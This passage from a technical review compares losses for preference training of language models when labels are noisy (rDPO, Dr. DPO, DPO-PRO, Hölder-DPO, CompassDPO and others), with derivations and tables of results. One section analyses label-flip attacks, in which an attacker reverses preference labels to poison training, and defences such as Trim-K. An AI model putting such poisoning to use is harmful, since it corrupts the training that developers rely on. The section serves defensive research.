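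If A wins a share q of the recorded labels, IPO's squared loss is lowest when A's margin over B is q − ½. When annotators truly prefer A with probability p, random flips at rate ε change this margin from p − ½ to (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Unlike in DPO, every margin shrinks by the same proportion, so a lower β can undo the shrinkage. Chowdhury and colleagues note that their correction also works for IPO. Applying it to the squared loss moves the target from ½ to 1/[2(1 − 2ε)], which is 0.83 at a 20% flip rate. This is equivalent to multiplying β by 0.6 in ordinary IPO, so anyone who tunes β may already be correcting for random flips unintentionally.

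IPO is still vulnerable to individual wrong labels despite its finite target. The gradient weight of its squared loss grows in proportion to the distance from the target. The weight is 9 at a margin of −4 and 1 at a margin of 0, so a single label that strongly contradicts the model has an even larger relative effect than in DPO.

### What rDPO guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues also bound how far a policy trained with rDPO can fall short of the best policy. For n comparisons, the gap in true reward is, with high probability, at most of order

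√κ / [γβ(1 − 2ε)] · √(dim/n),

where dim is the number of trained parameters. The number γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the margins that the policy can produce, and κ measures how well the reference model's responses cover the features that matter.

The bound requires a log-linear policy, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a language model, this would mean training only the last layer and freezing the rest. The best policy must belong to this class, preferences must follow Bradley–Terry, and flips must be random with a known rate. The weights and features must also be bounded, which rules out the endlessly growing margins described above.

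The bound also requires coverage, meaning that the reference model's responses must vary in every direction of the feature space. Comparisons can't reveal the value of a feature that never differs between two responses. For example, if the reference model never cites a source, no number of comparisons between its responses will show how much people value citations. This form of the bound also requires the collected comparisons to vary in every direction.

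The correction removes the bias from flipped labels but doesn't recover the lost information. With the other terms fixed, rDPO therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy comparisons as DPO would need clean ones for the same guarantee. Counting votes on close pairs gave the same factor.

The other terms can be much larger. For instance, γ falls from 0.25 when all margins are near 0 to 0.018 when the policy can produce margins up to 4, which raises the required number of comparisons about 200-fold. For neural networks that train more than the last layer, the theorem contains an extra error term that doesn't vanish with more data. The result is best read as showing how the effect of noise grows with the flip rate, since it can't be used to calculate how many comparisons a real model needs. It also gives no matching lower bound for uncorrected DPO, so it doesn't prove that rDPO does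 better.

### Film reviews and dialogue

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on a task with a known reward. GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, received the first 20 tokens of a film review from IMDb and had to continue it positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers discarded pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, kept 10,000 of the remaining pairs for training and flipped each label with 40% probability. They trained some policies directly on the comparisons for 1,000 steps. For others, they first trained a reward model and then used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives the average true reward of the reviews generated after training.

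| Loss | Policy trained directly | Reward model, then PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary loss, 40% flips | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO), 40% flips | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Unbiased loss (rDPO), 40% flips | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| IPO, 40% flips | 0.82 | – |
| SLiC (hinge loss), 40% flips | 0.90 | – |

The rDPO policy had reached a reward of 0.99 by step 200. The DPO policy's reward fell from 0.93 at step 200 to 0.72 at step 400, then recovered to 0.88. The rewards for the final DPO policy's reviews had a standard deviation of 0.32, which is what one would expect if about one review in eight were clearly negative and the rest clearly positive. The average of 0.88 is therefore probably due to occasional complete failures rather than to generally lukewarm reviews.

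These conditions suit rDPO unusually well. The researchers flipped labels at random at a single rate, and their classifier always put the higher-scoring review first, so no original label favoured the lower-scoring review, even when the scores were close. At a 40% flip rate, a label's weight at the start of training is 2.5 in rDPO, 0.5 in DPO and 0.1 in cDPO. Many optimisers rescale gradients, which removes much of a constant difference like this, but with those that don't, some of rDPO's early lead may come from taking larger steps.

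A second experiment used Anthropic's helpful–harmless dialogues without adding any flips. The true flip rate was unknown, so the researchers tried rDPO with ε at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. For comparison, they also trained DPO, and cDPO with the same ε. Language models judged whether each policy's response beat the one labelled better in the data. The researchers reported how much this win rate improved over that of the policy before preference training.

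| Policy | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

The advantage of rDPO over DPO is real-world evidence that artificial flips can't provide. But the advantage is small for GPT-2, the paper gives no error bars, and ε was tuned only for rDPO. The chosen ε is also well below the 25% that the agreement formula gives for this dataset. That formula counts close calls as flips, so a lower rate is plausible. Another possible explanation is that higher values of ε failed because rDPO pushed the margins too far.

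Wang and colleagues compared all these losses on newer models. They used Anthropic's dialogues and a set of Reddit summaries, and flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels on top of any noise already in the data. GPT-5 judged each policy's responses against those of the model before preference training. To test a reward model, they had it pick the best of 20 responses and compared that choice with the untrained model's usual response. The table gives win rates averaged over both datasets and all three flip rates.

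| Loss | Policy, Llama-3.2-3B | Policy, Qwen-3-1.7B | Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B | Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 65.9% | 75.5% | 63.9% |
| Label smoothing | 70.7% | 63.6% | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| rDPO's unbiased loss | 84.7% | 74.5% | 75.7% | 65.9% |
| Mixture | 85.9% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| IPO | 81.8% | 72.0% | – | – |

Smoothing again failed to help policies. The unbiased loss helped them a great deal but hardly helped the reward models. This may be because picking the best of 20 responses depends only on how the reward model ranks them, so correcting the size of the margins makes no difference. A policy's probabilities, however, depend directly on that size. The unbiased loss also helped in the PPO experiment, which fits this explanation because PPO uses the size of the reward.

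Flip correction probably doesn't account for all of the improvement in the policies. On the summaries with no added flips, Llama's win rate was 72.2% with DPO, 85.9% with rDPO and 86.5% with IPO. IPO doesn't use a flip rate, so other changes to the loss can produce most of that 14-point gain. Wang and colleagues attribute their own method's gains on unaltered data to noise already in the labels, but the experiment can't separate the effect of handling that noise from the benefits of a different training objective.

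### When the assumed rate is wrong

Developers rarely know the flip rate, so it matters how the corrections behave when the assumed rate is wrong. In the earlier example, with a 90% preference for A and a true flip rate of 20%, A wins 74% of the labels. The table shows where training would settle with unlimited labels.

| Assumed flip rate | Implied preference for A | Margin, rDPO or mixture | Margin, cDPO |
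|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| 20% (true rate) | 90% | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 110% | no limit | 0.39 |

Assuming too low a flip rate corrects only part of the shrinkage, which is still better than no correction. Assuming too high a rate is riskier. Overestimating it by 5 percentage points nearly doubles the margin, and overestimating it by 10 points leaves the margin unbounded. DPO divides margins by β when it converts them to probabilities, so when β is 0.1, a margin that is too large by 1.7 multiplies the odds between two responses by e^17, or about 24 million. In practice, training would stop long before the policy moved that far.

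Wang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about overestimates. They prove that their loss still has the right optimum whenever the true flip rate is no higher than the assumed one, so they advise setting the assumed rate high enough to cover any noise that might be present. The proof assumes that the true preference on every pair is certain, which makes the correct margin infinite and impossible to overshoot. Under that assumption, a 74% share must come from a flip rate of 26%. If annotators actually have a 90% preference, assuming a 26% flip rate turns it into certainty, and the model can no longer distinguish a mild preference from a strong one.

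The same assumption supports their claim that one high setting can also handle noise that varies from pair to pair. This works if every pair has a definite right answer and a flip rate below 50%. It can't correct pairs whose labels are mostly wrong, and it exaggerates preferences between responses that are nearly evenly matched.

In simulations by Luo and colleagues, losses that assumed a positive flip rate did worse than ordinary DPO when the data had no flips. The simulated preferences depended on a known set of features, and the error was the distance between the estimated and true feature weights, as a fraction of the true weights' size. It was 0.162 for ordinary DPO, 0.311 for the mixture loss and 0.445 for rDPO. This sensitivity to the assumed rate is one reason to use worst-case losses, which don't require a developer to commit to a single rate.

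### One rate for every label

A developer who knew the exact flip rate still wouldn't know which labels to distrust. cDPO and rDPO each shift the weight of every label by the same constant, whatever the prompt or the responses. The mixture loss weights labels differently according to the margin, but it starts from the same flip rate for every label, and its only evidence about a particular label is the model's own margin for that pair.

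In other simulations, Luo and colleagues flipped 10% to 40% of labels, either at random or depending on a feature unrelated to the true preference. In a third test, they flipped only 5% or 10% of labels, all from pairs with a true difference of at least 3.5. Besides the overall error, they measured the angle between the estimated and true weights. The angle does not depend on the size of the margins, only on how the model trades one feature off against another.

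| Flips and measure | DPO | rDPO | Mixture | DPO with the flips corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips: error | 0.632 | 0.406 | 0.385 | 0.162 |
| Random flips: angle | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.150 |
| Feature-dependent flips: error | 0.666 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.167 |
| Feature-dependent flips: angle | 0.591 | 0.592 | 0.571 | 0.153 |
| Flips on obvious pairs: angle | 0.150 | 0.147 | 0.093 | 0.078 |

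With random flips, rDPO reduced the overall error by about a third without improving the angle. It restored the size of the margins, but a model trained this way would rank new responses about as well as one trained without the correction. When flips depended on a feature, the angle was much worse for every loss, and neither correction improved it much. The mixture loss helped considerably only when flips were confined to obvious pairs. Flipped labels on these pairs contradict the model most strongly, so the mixture loss gives them little weight.

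A global correction can strengthen an error. In the earlier example, correct answers received only 38% of the labels when compared with confident but false ones, in a dataset with an overall flip rate of 11.5%. Correcting every pair for that overall rate lowers the 38% to (0.38 − 0.115)/0.77 = 34%. This trains the model to favour the false answers more strongly, because the formula treats the response with most of the labels as the true favourite.

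The correction changes disagreements over values in the same way, because the loss cannot distinguish a minority opinion from a mistake. If 60% of annotators prefer one response, 40% prefer the other, and none has made a mistake, correcting for an assumed 20% flip rate still raises the majority to 67%.

Luo and colleagues also tested cDPO and rDPO on a language model with randomly flipped labels. They gave both methods the true flip rate, but rDPO recovered only part of the performance DPO had lost to the noise, and cDPO did worse than DPO.

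## What can be done if the flip rate is unknown?

A developer who doesn't know the flip rate ε can change the training objective so that wrong labels have less effect, without identifying which labels are wrong. These methods replace ε with another setting, whose best value still depends on how noisy the labels are.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) treats the dataset as only an approximate guide to the comparisons that matter. It considers every distribution Q within some distance η of the data distribution P, and trains the model to do well on the worst of them:

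minimise over models: the maximum, over all Q within η of P, of the average loss under Q.

When KL divergence measures the distance, the worst Q has an exact form. With a penalty of λ per unit of divergence, it weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss/λ), so pairs with a high loss count for more. With the DPO loss and λ = 1, the weight is proportional to 1/σ(d).

Worst-case reweighting handles flipped labels poorly. In the earlier example of a policy with a margin of 2, ordinary DPO gave a flipped pair 7.4 times the weight of a correct one. Worst-case reweighting multiplies that ratio by another 7.4, so the flipped pair gets 55 times the weight.

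Worst-case training suits a different problem, where the model's users differ from the people who labelled the data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to DPO, using either KL divergence or Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If most annotators share the same preferences, ordinary DPO learns to favour the responses they like. The high-loss pairs may then come from an under-represented group, which is a good reason to give those pairs more weight.

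### Dr. DPO uses the best case

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents Dr. DPO as a worst-case method, yet Dr. DPO gives high-loss pairs less weight. This is because its inner problem maximises the log-likelihood, log σ(d), instead of the loss, which is the negative of log σ(d). The solution is therefore the nearby distribution that the model fits best.

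The derivation is short. Take the Q that maximises the average of log σ(d) minus β′ times the KL divergence from the data, where β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. The solution gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(log σ(d)/β′), which equals σ(d)^(1/β′). Putting this back into the objective and reversing the sign gives

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log[average of σ(d)^(1/β′)].

Wu and colleagues illustrate the reweighting with two pairs. The first has a loss of 0.1, and the second has a loss of 1.0 because its label is flipped. With β′ = 0.1, the weights become about 2 and 0, which lowers the total loss from 1.1 to 0.2, whereas a worst-case reweighting would have raised it.

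Choosing the best case makes sense when the errors are flips. If someone flipped a minority of labels in a clean dataset, the clean distribution should be near the recorded one and easier to fit. But the change of sign weakens the paper's main guarantee that the loss on the ideal distribution is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that shrinks with more data. That guarantee needs an upper bound on the loss, but the proof gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood, which is a lower bound on the loss.

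The default setting is β′ = 1, which amounts to maximising the average probability that the policy assigns to the recorded labels. Each pair's gradient weight is then proportional to σ(d)σ(−d), which is the same for a label and its reverse. A flipped label therefore contributes a gradient of the same size as a correct one on the same pair, so at every margin the net gradient favours the response with more labels. Random flips at a rate below 50% don't change which response has more labels, so the method needs no estimate of ε.

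However, the model loses information about how strong each preference is. In the earlier example, annotators prefer A 90% of the time, a margin of 2.20, but flipping 20% of the labels reduces A's share to 74%. With unlimited labels and β′ above 1, Dr. DPO learns a margin β′/(β′ − 1) times the one DPO would learn.

| β′ | Margin when A wins 74% of labels |
|---|---|
| Very large (ordinary DPO) | 1.05 |
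| 5 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 2.09 |
| 1 | no limit |

For close pairs, this stretching exactly cancels the shrinkage from random flips when β′ = 1/(2ε), so a β′ of 5 suits a flip rate of 10% and 2.5 suits 20%. Choosing β′ therefore amounts to assuming a flip rate. The default treats every majority as a certain preference, although real training stops before margins become infinite.

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's helpful–harmless dialogues. They measured how often the model's implied rewards ranked test pairs correctly, and how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the one labelled better in the data.

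| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO's accuracy is 2.6 points higher than DPO's without added flips and 3.6 points higher when 40% of the labels are flipped, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on the added noise. Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage on unaltered data to errors already in the dataset, but the different loss could also help for other reasons. The win rates are harder to interpret because Dr. DPO's rose by 5 points with 40% of the labels flipped, even though its accuracy fell by 7 points.

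### Uncertainty only about the preference

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that reweighting whole comparisons can put too much emphasis on improbable prompts and responses. Their method, DPO-PRO, still optimizes for the true worst case, but it takes the prompts and responses as given and treats only the preference probability as uncertain.

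Suppose q is the estimated probability that annotators prefer A to B, and d is the policy's margin for A over B. DPO-PRO considers every probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² / [q(1 − q)] ≤ ρ,

where ρ sets the size of the allowed error. The loss is a straight-line function of p, so the worst value is always at one end of the range. If the policy favours A, the worst case is q − √(ρq(1 − q)). If it favours B, the sign is plus, and the method cuts off values below 0 or above 1. Apart from that cut-off, the objective becomes

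DPO-PRO loss = qℓ(d) + (1 − q)ℓ(−d) + √(ρq(1 − q)) · |d|,

where ℓ(d) is again the ordinary loss. The last term penalises confidence in either direction. The penalty is largest when q is near 50% and disappears when q is 0 or 1.

DPO-PRO therefore reduces margins, whereas Dr. DPO increases them. With ρ = 0.1, a recorded preference of 74% gives a margin of 0.41, compared with 1.05 in ordinary training. DPO-PRO treats preferences between about 35% and 65% as ties, with a margin of zero. This protects against acting on a weak signal, but it doesn't correct for flips, which make recorded preferences weaker than the true ones.

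DPO-PRO also needs more information than one binary label per pair. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating q from several annotators' votes, repeated queries to a language model, or a reward model's scores. If a pair has only one label, q is 0 or 1 and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. The developer could replace the label with 1 − ε, but would then have to assume an error rate again.

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues used a reward model to supply the true preferences for UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied instructions, and mixed each preference with its reverse. The table gives the share of prompts on which the same reward model preferred the trained policy's response to the one chosen in the dataset.

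| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO does best at every noise level on this measure, but Dr. DPO does best at 30%. At 60%, DPO-PRO does better mainly because it learns less from the reversed preferences. A 60% flip rate reverses the majority on every pair and leaves all the recorded preferences between 40% and 60%, and DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 treats all of these as ties.

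The second DPO-PRO experiment trained a model to write reward functions for a maternal health programme in which health workers can make only a limited number of calls. Flipping 30% of preferences raised DPO-PRO's win rate from 35.3% to 63.9% and lowered DPO's from 55.0% to 45.0%. Such a large improvement from adding noise suggests that the measurements are unstable or that the original labels predicted the final evaluation poorly.

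### Losses that ignore extreme contradictions

In robust statistics, the study of estimates that tolerate bad data, the influence function measures how fast the fitted parameters change when a tiny share of bad data enters the dataset. A loss is redescending if a data point's influence first grows as the point becomes more extreme, then falls back towards zero.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) applies this idea to flipped preferences, where an extreme label is one that the policy contradicts by a very large margin. In DPO, the gradient weight of such a label approaches 1, apart from the factor β, so its influence is bounded but never disappears. The paper's method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies that weight by σ(d)^γ, where γ is a positive hyperparameter. For such a label, d is far below zero, so σ(d) is close to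 zero and the label has almost no influence.

For a dataset, the objective they minimise is

−(1 + γ) · average of σ(d)^γ + γ · average of σ(d)^(1+γ).

Its gradient contains an extra factor of σ(−d), so the weight in practice is proportional to σ(d)^γ · σ(−d)². The table compares this weight with those of the other losses, each scaled to equal 1 at a margin of zero.

| Margin of the recorded label | Worst-case KL (λ = 1) | DPO | Dr. DPO (β′ = 1) | Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) |
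|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 54.6 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| −2 | 7.4 | 1.76 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

Dr. DPO is redescending, because its weight is proportional to σ(d)^(1/β′) · σ(−d), which approaches zero for extreme contradictions. Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier alignment method, including Dr. DPO, is redescending, but with β′ = 1/γ, Dr. DPO's weight matches the one in their own theorem. The mixture loss for a known flip rate is also redescending.

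At the default γ = 2, Hölder-DPO also gives a label and its reverse equal weight, so it pushes the model towards certainty about whichever response the majority prefers. Like the mixture loss, it is slow to correct a model that is confidently wrong.

Hölder-DPO can also estimate the contaminated share. If flipped labels have no influence, the model is fitting only the clean part of the data, which contains a share 1 − ε of the total. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model's probabilities by an adjustable number, find the value that fits best, and subtract it from 1. Their formula simplifies to

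estimated share = 1 − (average of σ) · (average of σ^γ) / (average of σ^(1+γ)),

where σ stands for the probability σ(d) that the trained model gives each recorded label. If the model is certain that 80% of labels are right and 20% are wrong, all three averages are 0.8 and the estimate is 20%.

The estimate assumes that the true model would give flipped labels almost no probability, which is false for pairs with similar rewards. If every pair differed in reward by 1 and nobody flipped a label, a model with the correct Bradley–Terry probabilities would still produce an estimate of 14%. The estimate would rise to 27% if the model had become certain about every pair, as this loss encourages.

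Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped. At γ = 2, it estimated a flip rate of 24%. Of the pairs it flagged, 93% were truly flipped, so it found about 55% of all the flips. Raising γ to 6 increased the estimate to 41% and the share of flips found to about 86%, but only 83% of the flagged pairs were truly flipped. A developer who didn't know the true rate couldn't tell which γ gave the more accurate estimate.

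The estimates were nearly perfect on a version of Anthropic's dialogues in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses. Those pairs are unusually easy, since a model can detect the flips by learning to recognise GPT-4's writing. On the original dialogues, the estimated flip rate was about 25%. Many of the flagged pairs involved harmful requests for which both responses gave information, so at least some were probably close calls rather than flips.

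The training results are more encouraging. When 40% of the preference labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset were flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 63.1% with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO and 58.0% with DPO. Fujisawa and colleagues caution that their approach treats the majority as correct and minority opinions as noise, so it is unsuitable for questions on which people legitimately disagree.

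### Limiting each batch

Training updates a model from small batches of comparisons, so a few pairs can dominate an update even if they are a small part of the dataset. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that updates became more concentrated in a few pairs as DPO training continued, while accuracy on held-out pairs stopped improving or fell. The method limits the direction and size of each batch's update.

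To control direction, CompassDPO finds the pairs whose labels the policy contradicts most strongly and replaces part of each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label. It limits the average replacement across the batch to 30%. This step begins only after 30% of training, because the policy's margins mean little at the start. To control size, it then lowers losses above the batch's 70th percentile partway towards that threshold, so hard pairs still contribute but with less weight.

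Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF with randomly flipped labels. GPT-4.1 mini judged the win rates, and a separate safety classifier counted unsafe responses.

| Method | Win rate, 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Unsafe, 0% flips | Unsafe, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
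| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO did best throughout, though its win rate was only 1.6 to 2.5 points above Dr. DPO's. Both methods already beat DPO by a large margin without added flips, and their win rates fell further than DPO's as the flip rate rose to 30%, by 4.8 and 4.5 points compared with 2.4. The results are therefore stronger evidence that CompassDPO improves training on this dataset than that it is especially resistant to flips. Limiting the size of the updates contributed more than changing their direction.

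### Deliberately reversed labels

An attacker would reverse the labels whose reversal does the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes that the attacker can reverse at most K of N labels, and presents a defence that doesn't need to identify the reversed labels.

The defence, like rDPO's guarantee, assumes a log-linear policy with fixed features. A correct label pushes the parameters with weight βσ(−d), and the reversed label pushes them the opposite way with weight βσ(d). These weights add to β, so a flip changes the pair's gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features. The developer can calculate the size of this change before training, whichever label the data contains. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest changes, and Soft-Trim-K gradually reduces their weight instead.

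Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient after an attack and trimming differs from the clean, untrimmed gradient by at most

b + Kδ/(N − K),

where b is the change that trimming would cause in clean data and δ is the largest flip effect among the remaining pairs. Suppose N is 10,000, K is 100, the removed pairs have an average flip effect of 0.15, and δ is 0.05. The attack can then shift the trimmed gradient by at most 0.0005, compared with up to 0.0015 without trimming.

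But removing informative pairs also has a drawback. In this example, the paper's explicit upper limit for b is 0.002, so the total guarantee is 0.0025, which is worse than the 0.0015 limit without trimming. Trimming gives a worse guarantee for any set of values, because the limit for b includes the full effect of the removed pairs. Trimming can still help if the removed pairs would have moved the model in much the same direction as the rest, because b is then small.

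The proof also doesn't extend to ordinary language-model training, where the features change as the network learns and a flip no longer has a fixed effect. Yang and colleagues tested nonlinear policies only in preliminary experiments with small models.

### Choosing the replacement for ε

| Method | Setting | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | β′ | Default of 1; the best value fell as flips increased |
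| DPO-PRO | ρ, plus an estimate of q for each pair | Tried 0.008, 0.03 and 0.1; larger values helped at 60% flips |
| Hölder-DPO | γ | Fixed at 2 in the main experiments |
| CompassDPO | Limit on reversal, loss threshold, capping strength, warm-up | Defaults of 30%, 70th percentile, 0.5 and 30% of training |
| Trim-K | K | An upper limit on reversed labels, supplied by the developer |

Fixed defaults are convenient but can reduce performance when the data is cleaner than expected. On UltraFeedback without flips, DPO-PRO's win rate was 2.6 points below DPO's with ρ = 0.1 and 2.8 points above it with ρ = 0.008. Liu and colleagues supported three of CompassDPO's defaults with results from the same model and test set as the flip experiment, so its lead in that experiment may be somewhat overstated.

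Tuning β′ with the usual loss on held-out labels from the same annotators has the validation problem described earlier, and would tend to favour a large β′ even if a smaller one produced a better policy. The developer could choose β′ more reliably with a small set of trusted comparisons.

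## Can training find and correct the wrong comparisons?

A loss that treats every label by the same rule can limit the damage from flips, but it leaves the wrong labels in the data. Some methods instead try to identify the wrong comparisons and discard them, reduce their influence or reverse them. A single label doesn't show whether it was flipped, so these methods check it against a model's predictions. In most of them, that model is trained on the same labels it is used to check.

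### Ranking pairs with several reward models

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) ranks comparisons by how far several reward models agree with the recorded label. If three reward models score the response labelled as better above the other by margins of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.4, the label is probably correct. If the margins are −1.1, −0.8 and −1.3, all three models score the other response higher, and the developer can reverse the label or drop the pair. If they are 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, the average is close to zero and the developer can soften the label, for example by label smoothing.

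Using several models reduces the effect of chance in any one training run. It doesn't remove errors that come from the data, because models trained on the same biased comparisons tend to give the same wrong answers. Ranking comparisons by margin also fails if the models have memorised the labels, because they then give flipped labels a positive margin.

### Discarding a pair or absorbing its error

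ROPO (Liang and colleagues, 2025) can discard a comparison but never reverses one. Luo and colleagues describe it as learning a non-negative weight for each pair while keeping the sum of the weights fixed. If no weight can exceed 1, the total weighted loss is lowest when the pairs with the lowest losses get full weight and the rest get none. For example, if four pairs have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 2.1 and the weights must sum to 3, the last pair gets zero weight.

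The budget is an assumption about how much of the data is bad, and a wrong assumption distorts the remaining preferences. Suppose 100 pairs all have a true reward difference of 1 and nobody has flipped a label. Annotators will still choose the worse response in about 27 of them. Removing the 20 pairs with the highest losses leaves 73 labels for the better responses and 7 for the worse ones, so the fitted difference rises from 1 to 2.3.

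R3M (Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) keeps every pair but lets an adjustable offset absorb a suspected error. Its idea, in the form that extends to DPO, is to add an offset s to each margin and charge for its size:

loss = −log σ(d + s) + τ|s|.

The setting τ controls how heavily the offset s is penalized. Most pairs should need no offset, so the method uses a penalty that keeps many offsets at exactly zero. Setting the loss's slope with respect to s to zero shows that the other offsets grow until σ(−(d + s)) equals τ, so a pair's gradient weight can never exceed τ. With τ = 0.2, a label at a margin of −2 gets an offset of 3.39, and its weight falls from 0.88 to 0.2.

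The weight then stays at 0.2 however obvious the error is, so a flipped label always pushes the model somewhat in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues criticise this bias. At the same setting, a label at a margin of 1 also gets an offset, even though the model agrees with it. R3M's theory covers corrupted comparisons, but only if their share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, and there is no reason to expect human annotators' errors to become rarer in this way.

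### Predicting flips from the content

FA-DPO, the method that Xu and colleagues built on their model of content-dependent flips, gives each pair its own flip probability ε. It then uses the mixture loss from earlier with that value in place of a single rate. A logistic regression predicts ε from three kinds of feature:

- the average length of the two responses and the difference between their lengths;
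- the average log-probability that the policy gives them, and the difference, as signs of how hard the text is to follow;
- the average of their implied rewards, and the size of the margin.

None of these features changes if the two responses swap places, so the regression predicts how error-prone a pair is without using information about which response won. When ε is below 0.5, the loss gives contradicted labels less weight. At 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 the gradient reverses and trains the policy towards the other response. Unlike cDPO and rDPO, FA-DPO can therefore in principle push the policy the right way on pairs whose labels are mostly wrong.

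After a warm-up, training alternates between updating the flip model and updating the policy. Xu and colleagues prove that if the flip probabilities are right, the loss on flipped data has the same minimum as the ordinary loss on clean data. They also prove that if the policy's preference probabilities are right, gradient descent on the flip model converges quickly. Each result about one model assumes the other is already right, so the results don't show that the two models will correct each other from a poor start.

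The labels alone can't distinguish a true preference for false answers from frequent label flips. In the earlier example, annotators preferred correct answers to confident but false ones 80% of the time, but 70% of the labels flipped, so correct answers won only 38% of labels. A true preference of 20% with a flip rate of 30% produces the same 38%. In general, replacing the true preference p by 1 − p and the flip rate ε by 1 − ε leaves the recorded rate unchanged. FA-DPO can distinguish the two explanations only through the pattern across other pairs, and none of its features directly measures whether an answer is true.

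### Splitting a pair among three states

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add the possibility that a comparison was close to a tie, so that neither direction deserves much weight. Their method treats each label as partly clean, partly flipped and partly tied. It first standardises the policy's margin:

z = (d − running mean of d) / running standard deviation of d.

It then gives each state a score. The score rises with z for "clean", falls with z for "flipped", and for "tied" falls as z moves away from zero in either direction. Each score also includes a starting preference for its state. A softmax, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1, gives the shares q, and the loss is

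q_clean · ℓ(d) + q_flip · ℓ(−d) + q_tie · log(1 + e^|d|).

The last term is smallest when the margin is zero, so tied pairs push the policy's margin towards zero rather than dropping out of training.

Suppose the three states start equal and both temperatures, which control how sharply the scores respond to z, are 1. The method then gives a pair with z = −2 a 96% probability of being flipped, 2% of being clean and 2% of being tied. It mixes the loss weighted by these probabilities with the ordinary DPO loss. The weighted loss's share of the mix is proportional to how much one state dominates, up to a fixed maximum. If the maximum is 50%, 46% of this pair's total loss is on the reversed label. The method uses DPO alone at the start of training, when margins carry little information.

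Because the method subtracts the mean margin, it can lean towards treating a label as flipped even when the policy agrees with it. For example, if the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a pair with a positive margin of 0.3 has z = −1.4. In a typical batch, about half the pairs will fall below the mean, whatever the true flip rate.

Cho and colleagues report that PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. In their main comparison, with three models trained on UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO did best in 15 of 21 cases. Its win rate varied widely. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 66.9% on one benchmark and 42.5% on another.

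ROPO was often a close second to PLC-DPO. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO's answers beat DPO's on 56.8% of AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and ROPO's beat DPO's on 56.5%. RE-PO weights the recorded and reversed labels by their estimated probabilities of being right. It scored below DPO on six of seven benchmarks for the same model, so correcting individual pairs doesn't reliably improve on using them as recorded.

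### A reliability weight for each comparison

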